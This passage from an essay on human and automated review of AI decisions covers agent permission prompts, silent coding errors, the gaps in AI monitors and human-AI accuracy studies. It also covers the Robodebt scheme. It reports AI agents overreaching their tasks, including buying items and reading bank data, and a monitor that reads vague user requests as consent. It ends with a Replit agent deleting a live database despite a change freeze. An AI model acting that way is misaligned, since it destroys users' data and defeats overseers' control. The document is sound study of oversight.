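People with no professional software background caught more in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

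Participants who had to approve each of an AI agent's 18 actions blocked 59.6 percent of the seven that went too far. For another group, a model reviewed the actions first and escalated 10, including all seven unwanted ones. This group still approved 46 percent of the unwanted actions. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make reviewers stricter.

The plain descriptions may help explain why these people caught more than Anthropic's testers. The session was also short, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention.

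Approving an overreaching action was sometimes reasonable. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it. In both groups, more than 80 percent of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have been glad it did. An automated check can apply Yan's definition consistently, but only the user knows whether they wanted the call.

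### Silent errors in finished work

Users also have to judge the work an agent hands back, where the problem may be something missing. A silent error produces no failed test, warning or other visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied checks caught in two, and had an error that they missed in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

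One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know something was wrong.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39 percent. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Silent errors |
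|---|---|
| Included in the analysis | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Participant tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The test produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Participant recognised the error | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two errors without a test aimed at the requirements.)

More participants failed at deciding what to test than at any other step. Nearly all did some extra checking, but in 23 cases the checks were only general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. Choosing a useful test takes expert judgment about what could be wrong. Success rose with programming skill, from 16.7 percent among beginners to 39.1 percent among intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent among advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The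 beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Participants rarely realised they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were only slightly higher when they had found and fixed the error, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught it. Time was a better guide, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although repairing an error also takes time.

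A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, the lower figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

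Feedback may have had a larger effect. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, after which the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. In the second half, more of their checks exposed the error and they were better at recognising it, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most experiments on human oversight of AI use artificial checking tasks. Here, two-thirds of the agent's first attempts contained an error, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a good agent normally would. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and so not worth much effort.

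### What Anthropic's automated check can recognise

Since people miss so much, another AI model could review the agent instead. Anthropic's check is a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It checks potentially risky actions against more than 20 rules, including rules on mass deletion and sending internal data outside the organisation. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. When it blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

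Someone can write a rule against mass deletion without knowing the project, but a reviewer deciding whether a user wanted a particular deletion needs to know what the user meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions, and the check allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not mention.

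The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it would interrupt people far less than prompts do. Anthropic still advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Judging what ought to be there

Some reviews depend almost entirely on knowledge of the project. For example, many software projects have a file of instructions for coding agents, such as which commands to run or which files to leave alone. No test will fail if an instruction is unnecessary or out of date. A missing instruction is just as hard to detect automatically, like the caseworker's unwritten rule about the cannery's late payslips.

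Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 validated concerns that people had raised about changes to these files. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the rest of each project. Codex raised 1.3 percent of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2 percent and OpenCode 3.9 percent. Together, they raised 6.9 percent.

The AI reviewers were especially bad at judging whether an instruction was worth having. One human reviewer had written of a file, "I don't think this does anything useful, it just lists dependencies." The AI reviewers found one of the 146 concerns about trivial or low-value content and none of the 38 about files, commands or practices that had never existed. In one of those 38 cases, OpenCode listed the mistaken passage among the file's strengths.

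Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are blind to the concerns that most need human judgment. Their figures support a broader conclusion, because the AI reviewers also missed nearly all of the more mechanical problems. At best, they caught about 7 percent of broken commands and links and about 3 percent of formatting problems.

The same kind of tool does much better on ordinary code. Individual tools found 20 to 32 percent of the problems in one benchmark the researchers cite, and the strongest tool found more than 70 percent in another. The tools may do worse on instruction files because reviewing them is an unfamiliar task. Codex, for example, dismissed about a third of the changes in a single sentence each.

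The method also counts only concerns that particular people had raised, so an AI reviewer got no credit for a valid point that nobody else had made. Two people reviewing the same file would raise different concerns. The Codex and Claude Code reviews used models that already had newer versions when the study came out. The results are good evidence that these tools should not replace the people reviewing instruction files, but they don't show what an automated reviewer could do with better guidance on what to look for.

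### Finding what a clinical note leaves out

Fox and colleagues tested such guidance on AI-written clinical notes. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. They then asked models to compare the notes with the consultation transcripts.

Across eight versions of the test, the models ranked the flawed copy below the accurate one 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained added or altered material, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Omissions are harder to detect because they leave no false statement in the note to compare with the transcript.

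Rewording the instructions helped little. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because this turns a vague question about what is missing into a series of specific ones. The most sensitive version flagged 37 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6 percent of the complete ones. This version needed more computing time to reason, and the same instructions performed close to chance without it.

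Physicians may not do much better. In the study by Biro and colleagues, they caught about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages, whether or not the errors were omissions, but that task is too different for a direct comparison.

The method can detect only omissions of facts that someone mentioned in the consultation. If a patient mentions an allergy to an antibiotic and the note leaves it out, the check may find the gap because the allergy is on the list of facts. An ulcer that nobody brings up will not be on that list. To find that gap, the check would also need a list of the questions a competent physician would have asked.

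### When a weaker reviewer is enough

An expert can sometimes put the missing knowledge into a test that any reviewer can use. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) call a disputed requirement groundable when an independent check available to the reviewer can settle whether the work meets it. They studied 154 attempts by the model GPT-5.4 to fix problems in existing software. Hidden tests showed that 101 had failed, most often because something was missing.

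In one case, the software was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check that the value was one of the two, but the programming language Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. The fix looks right to anyone who doesn't know this or doesn't think of it.

The researchers asked six AI models, all from older or smaller classes than the agent, to accept or reject the fixes. They set aside 122 attempts for the main comparison. When GPT-4.1 received organised but unverified notes on each fix, it rejected 69 percent of the bad fixes but also 62 percent of the good ones. When the reviewers received the hidden test results, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 attempts correctly, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, caught 98 percent of the bad fixes and rejected none of the good ones.

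Larger models were not reliably better reviewers. When given only the unverified notes, the largest model caught 28 percent of the bad fixes, while the smallest caught 70 percent but also rejected three-quarters of the good ones.

The reviewers had only to read the results of the same hidden tests that had determined which fixes counted as correct, so their near-perfect scores are less surprising than they look. The people who wrote those tests had already supplied most of the expert judgment by working out what the software should do.

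Reviewers would not normally have those hidden tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write new ones. They kept a test only if the unfixed software failed it. Using these tests, other automatic checks and the smallest reviewer, the system rejected 76 percent of the bad fixes, but also 66 percent of the good ones.

Passing a generated test was very weak evidence that a fix was good. Of the fixes that passed, 30 percent were good, compared with 26 percent of all fixes. Failures were somewhat more informative, since 82 percent of the fixes that failed were bad, compared with 74 percent overall. A generated test would have caught the error with true and false only if it tried a number that Python treats as equal to one of them, and the agent had overlooked that kind of case.

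## Whether reviewers act on what they notice, and correct more than they spoil

A failed test can block a bad fix automatically, but a person who suspects an error still has to decide to intervene. The fourth premise of the argument for human review is that reviewers act on what they notice in time to make a difference. The fifth is that their corrections do more good than their wrong overrides do harm. This last premise is more doubtful, because in many experiments an AI system made better decisions alone than with a person making the final choice.

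### Noticing an error without acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured separately whether reviewers noticed errors and whether they acted on them. EduPanel is an AI system that grades teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first graded 12 videos without it. They then saw its grades and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each grade, and could change their own. The researchers had moved some of the AI's grades by at least two points, and the analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the system could be wrong but did not mention altering its grades.

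The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct grades. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. But they revised their own grades almost as often when the AI was right (17 percent) as when it was wrong (21 percent). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating.

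This is weaker evidence of a failure to act than it seems, because the experts had already graded each video independently. An expert who disagreed with a wrong AI grade could be right to leave their own grade unchanged. In most review jobs, the system's decision takes effect unless the reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who disagrees but does nothing lets the error through. To measure that, the experiment would have needed to make the AI's grade final unless the expert changed it.

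People can also have evidence of an error and fail to learn from it. In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw the results. Both groups responded equally well, but the physicians struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

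### What stops reviewers from acting

A reviewer who is sure of an error may still lack the time or the authority to correct it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a bail court in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention before trial. A pretrial services officer can recommend departing from the algorithm, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. The judge can depart from it for any reason, but usually decides from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. An officer may therefore be unable to act on important information that the judge has little chance to learn.

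Disagreeing also tends to take more work than agreeing. Allegheny's call workers, for example, needed a supervisor's approval to close a call that had the mandatory label, but not to follow the label. A rule like this may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a worker with a mild doubt and a long queue a reason to ignore the doubt.

Reviewers may also follow recommendations to avoid blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If so, when a released defendant commits a crime, the judge would face less blame for having followed a recommendation than for having overridden one.

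Fear of blame could also make reviewers act on their doubts in only one direction. People can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This may be why nearly all the overrides that officers recommended in the mid-Atlantic court were for harsher treatment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny altered the judges' decisions without noticeably improving them.

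### Algorithm aversion

Removing these obstacles would lead to more overrides, which is an improvement only if most of them are right. One reason to doubt that they would be is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People often forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's, even when the algorithm makes fewer. In some experiments, though, people prefer an algorithm's advice.

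Aversion and automation bias can both occur among people doing the same job. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 studies, reports that confident users tend to reject correct advice, while unsure users are more likely to accept wrong advice. Confidence would do no harm if it matched ability, and high performers are better at rejecting wrong advice. But a confident reviewer of average ability may override the system often and usually be wrong when they do.

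To tell aversion from useful knowledge, researchers have to compare the results of reviewers' decisions with what the system would have achieved alone.

### Combinations compared with the better of the two

The best-known comparison is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

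The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. Working alone, people classified 55 percent of the reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69 percent, 4 points below the AI's own accuracy. They identified 81 percent of the birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI, 17 points above the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

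These experiments mostly used older AI classifiers. The results also varied widely, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. One could reasonably hope that people work better with language models, which can discuss a case with them.

The newer evidence doesn't support that hope so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a set of AI agents that finds and analyses new experiments on generative AI. By October 2026, it had covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Without the eight experiments with the most unusual results, it shrinks to −0.20. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled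 different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

One objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 papers included feedback. When people received explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the estimate is uncertain and no study had tested feedback by experimentally varying it.

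The objection is a good reason not to treat the average as a fixed limit on what people can do. It is less reassuring about existing review jobs, because many of them also lack feedback.

Some individual studies are also exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on the scores they got working alone, including on questions GPT-4o could not solve, so they were not simply copying its answers. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and people may have had more to add to it than they would to a current one.

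### When judges override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues studied real decisions rather than experimental tasks, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in the mid-Atlantic bail court between 2016 and 2020. The law directs judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges went against the algorithm's recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

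It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, partly because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, even if the judge predicts it well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

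The other problem is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They could therefore extrapolate from the most lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved.

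They found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The algorithm was a simple points system, but it predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated algorithms.

The remaining 10 percent, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, but they used other information differently. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent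 crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

A court could not have identified the better judges by their number of overrides or years of experience, since the two groups were alike in both. It would have needed to follow up many of each judge's decisions. The judges worked mainly from a written report, so the study provides little evidence of how well they would have done if they had questioned defendants themselves.

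### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

Medical trials increasingly include the comparison that most of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* left out. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases, listing up to three diagnoses for each. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone.

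The clinicians were good at resisting wrong advice, and a wrong suggestion led someone to abandon a right answer in only 1 of 69 cases. But they often rejected good advice. In 178 cases, the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and the clinician accepted the correction in only 85 of them. If these clinicians had been reviewing GPT-5's diagnoses before the diagnoses took effect, they would have wrongly overridden GPT-5 in many of the other 93 cases.

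*From Tool to Teammate* reports a smaller gap. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnostic cases, some with a system that compared their assessment with the AI's and commented on the differences. These clinicians were 85 percent accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent accurate when they gave theirs first. The AI alone was 90 percent accurate, but its lead over them could be due to chance.

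The table puts these trials beside the two tasks from the 2024 meta-analysis.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing kidney cases | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Diagnosis with a collaborative AI | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* allows a rough count of what clinicians corrected and spoiled. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, each time giving a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. The AI helped them a great deal, since 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. But when clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were right only 33 times out of 104.

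The published counts imply that clinicians ended with the right diagnosis when the AI's was wrong in at most 38 assessments. In nearly as many, 33, the clinician and the AI had agreed on the right diagnosis and the clinician then changed it to a wrong one. There were also 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis. If the AI was right in more than a handful of those, which is likely given its accuracy elsewhere in the study, clinicians spoiled more of its diagnoses than they corrected.

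Other results are less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria, and concluded that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether social science research could be reproduced. Human teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than human teams without AI.

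### Whether a bad average is a reason to remove the reviewer

An organisation should remove its reviewers if the average reviewer makes the system's decisions worse, reviewers see only what the system sees, and the system is better at judging it. The fake hotel reviews met these conditions, since everything relevant was in the text, and so did the ear images. Adding a person to such a task will probably make the decisions less accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar view of decisions that can be checked and that AI already makes better, except where people have designed the collaboration to avoid the loss.

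A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still reduce losses by catching rare but very costly errors, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose that in 10,000 cases a reviewer wrongly changes 100 good decisions, at a cost of $500 each, and corrects 10 bad ones that would have cost $20,000 each. Accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, but losses fall by $150,000 before the cost of the reviewer's time. Anyone making this argument needs evidence that the reviewer catches those 10 bad decisions, since people are especially likely to miss rare errors.

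It also fails when some reviewers have information the system lacks. In the bail court, banning all overrides would have reduced misconduct overall, but it would also have lost what the six or so best judges knew. Letting only those judges override the algorithm would have done better than either banning overrides or allowing them for every judge, provided the court could identify the best judges reliably.

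The most common mistake is to rely on test cases that leave out what only someone present would know. Someone who writes a medical case for an experiment normally includes every fact needed to reach the diagnosis. A patient with an unmentioned ulcer would make a poor test case, because nobody could reach the right answer from the text. The AI and the clinician therefore start with the same information, and the clinician loses the main advantage that review is supposed to provide. Bentegeac and colleagues make this point about their own trial, which they say cannot justify replacing clinicians because real clinical data are fragmented and noisy.

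*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies, but only 1,048 used data from real patients. Language models did better than people in 33 percent of the direct comparisons, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was. The studies ended in September 2025, so current models would probably beat people more often. But a model's improvement on written cases is poor evidence that it would have learned about the ulcer.

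*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites a study in outpatient clinics in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. In the paper's own small study, nine primary care physicians increased their adherence to guidelines from 50.5 to 70 percent after seeing AI recommendations. One physician rejected a recommendation to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. But measuring guideline adherence favors the AI, and a physician who departs from a guideline for a good local reason scores lower.

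People's knowledge may also be valuable even when they are poor reviewers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combining the separate diagnoses of people and AI systems gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. Nobody in such a combination can overrule the others. In the kidney trial, the clinicians themselves chose between their first answers and GPT-5's suggestions. They might have added more to GPT-5's accuracy if a formula had weighted and combined the two instead.

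### How stronger models change the balance

As a system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct decisions. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 150 decisions and spoils 95. If it is wrong in 2 percent, the same reviewer corrects 60 and spoils 98. At this level of skill, the reviewer lowers accuracy once the system's error rate falls below about 3.2 percent.

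Reviewers may override a better system less often, and so spoil fewer correct decisions, but they may also check it less and correct fewer errors. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer below the break-even point could still be worth keeping if the errors in the 60 corrected decisions were much more serious than those in the 98 spoiled ones.

Better models will remove some kinds of error faster than others. A stronger model can reason better about a patient's record and may ask better questions, so a physician who reads the same record has less and less to add. But a physician who knows of an ulcer that the patient never mentioned can still contribute, even if the model diagnoses every other case that physician reviews better than the physician does.

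## What is lost when no one reviews the decision

A physician who knows about a patient's ulcer can stop a prescription renewal only by seeing it before it goes through. The sixth premise is that nothing else does the reviewer's work when no one reviews the decision. But a reviewer does several jobs, and full autonomy removes some of them immediately while leaving others partly in place.

### Four functions of the correction channel

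Human reviewers can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, ask the person concerned for facts, and tell the system's owners that a type of case is going wrong. Review also gives someone the power to halt the system.

In the first phase of the Utah pilot, one physician could hold a prescription renewal, phone the patient and suggest that Doctronic add a question about ulcers, all in one morning. That physician could not halt the pilot. Most of the medical board wanted the state to suspend it, but the state declined.

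| Function | What full autonomy removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a wrong decision in time | A person's chance to stop each one | Automatic checks, and escalation of known gaps |
| Asking the person concerned | Questions that only a reviewer would think of | Questions the system asks, and facts that people bring to an appeal |
| Telling the owners about a pattern | Reports from people who see every case | Appeals, complaints, audits and monitoring of results |
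| Halting the system | Nothing directly | The owners, a regulator or a court can still do it |

When no one reviews an automated decision, no reviewer can stop it before it takes effect. An appeal usually starts afterward, so it can repair harm but seldom prevent it.

Automated systems can still gather information through questions. A fixed form contains only the questions its designers thought of, while a language model can generate follow-up questions, so it preserves more of a reviewer's ability to ask them. Both lack the knowledge a clinician would have from treating the patient last month.

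Owners can still receive reports without reviewers, though usually later. Having reviewers doesn't guarantee reports either. A physician who corrects the same mistake every week without telling Doctronic protects those patients, but the company learns nothing from it.

A fully autonomous system can still be shut off, but it no longer has human reviewers, who see the most cases and are often the first to have a reason to ask for a shutdown.

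### How long a repeated error can last

Suppose a benefits agency makes 500 decisions a day and a knowledge gap makes 2 percent of them wrong, so ten people a day get the wrong decision. Suppose also that the agency will recognise the problem once it has ten confirmed examples. (All of these figures are invented.)

If reviewers see every case and catch 29 percent of the wrong decisions, as in the cost model, they find ten in about three and a half days. By then the system has made about 34 wrong decisions, and 24 of them have taken effect.

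Suppose nobody reviews the decisions, 5 percent of the people harmed appeal, and each ruling takes 60 days. The agency receives one appeal every two days. The tenth appeal arrives on day 20 and the tenth ruling on day 80. By then the agency has made 800 wrong decisions.

The reviewers in this example miss seven errors out of ten. They still find the pattern far sooner, because they review every case straight away instead of waiting for someone to complain.

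The number of wrong decisions by the time of the last ruling, W, is:

W = n/s + rD

Here n is the number of rulings needed, s is the share of harmed people who appeal, r is the number of wrong decisions per day, and D is the number of days a ruling takes. In the example, n/s is 200 and rD is 600, so three-quarters of the wrong decisions happen while the agency waits for rulings. Doubling the share who appeal would prevent 100 wrong decisions, and halving the waiting time would prevent 300.

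If the agency made 5,000 decisions a day instead of 500, the formula's first term would stay at 200 but the second would grow to 6,000.

The errors add up this fast because a gap in one system affects every case it applies to. If one of an office's 20 caseworkers doesn't know that the local cannery pays its seasonal staff a month late, that person will mishandle about a twentieth of the cannery workers' cases, and a colleague may notice. Software that lacks the rule will mishandle all of them. One advantage of uniform errors is that once the software's owners understand the gap, they can search for every affected case and correct them together.

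The example optimistically assumes that people know they have been harmed and that the agency will act on the rulings. If the system renews a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer, the patient has received what they asked for and may see no reason to appeal. If nobody appeals, s is zero and there is never a tenth ruling.

### What Robodebt stopped doing

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, which began in 2015 and relied on averaged income until November 2019. The government later appointed the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) to investigate it. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes how staff did the work before the scheme began.

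The Department of Human Services already compared the income people had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department demanded money back only after this inquiry.

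The employer's answer mattered because the law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office's figure could cover a whole year. As in Michigan, the missing fact was when the person had earned the money.

Under Robodebt, the department sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the total, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given. It then calculated a debt for any fortnight when this average was too high for the benefit paid. The department no longer asked the employer, and in most cases it intended no officer to be involved. The expected savings depended on this. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and compliance officers had instructions to send people to the website.

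The burden of correction therefore moved to the recipients, who had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business. Others were unhelpful, and recipients did not have the legal powers that an officer could use to get information from them.

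Many people never replied. The department had reason to expect this, because about 60 percent of the recipients in its 2015 pilots had not responded. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. Others correctly confirmed their annual income without being warned that the system would average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

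The change in speed was just as large. In September 2016, the scheme went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of files the department's officers had reviewed in a year. At the old rate, the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original plan would have taken more than 43 years to review. Because officers could review only a limited number of files, some real overpayments went unrecovered, but a bad method could also affect only a limited number of people.

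### Why rulings against Robodebt did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn government decisions. But the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients first had to work that out. Some did, and won their appeals. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a ruling of 8 March 2017 by Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. Carney concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and directed the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records.

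The department did not appeal. It corrected the cases the tribunal sent back and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients, and even other tribunal members, might not know about them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that an appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the cases public. The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

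The department had other warnings. Its analysis in 2014 had shown that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, although the summary doesn't give the size of the differences. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that year that averaging might not comply with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The commission found that the head of the department had failed to engage with her concerns.

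Telling the owners therefore achieved little, because the people who could halt the scheme did not want to. Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the legal requirements. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department had paused the scheme in January and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. The commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for cabinet.

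Court cases finally ended the averaging. In September 2019, while two people were challenging their debts in the Federal Court, the government's most senior legal adviser told it that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. In November, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion.

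Robodebt is strong evidence that a right of appeal cannot replace the other parts of a correction channel. It is less clear how much harm came from removing human reviewers. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor, but an earlier version, which staff ran by hand in 2015, also greatly increased the use of averaging. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but over the next three financial years the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of the debts it calculated.

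Staff who had to use averages repeated the software's error, as investigators in Michigan had. The earlier process protected people mainly because an officer had to find out what they had earned and could require their employer to answer. The scheme could have kept that protection with fewer staff, for example by requesting fortnightly records automatically, but the department would have saved less.

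### When correction comes too late

When harm is permanent, finding the error later can protect only other people. Refunds could not undo all the harm the debts had done. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

When an AI agent deletes data, whether the loss is permanent may depend on a backup. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. Lemkin wrote in public posts that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told the agent to freeze all changes and ask permission before making any more.

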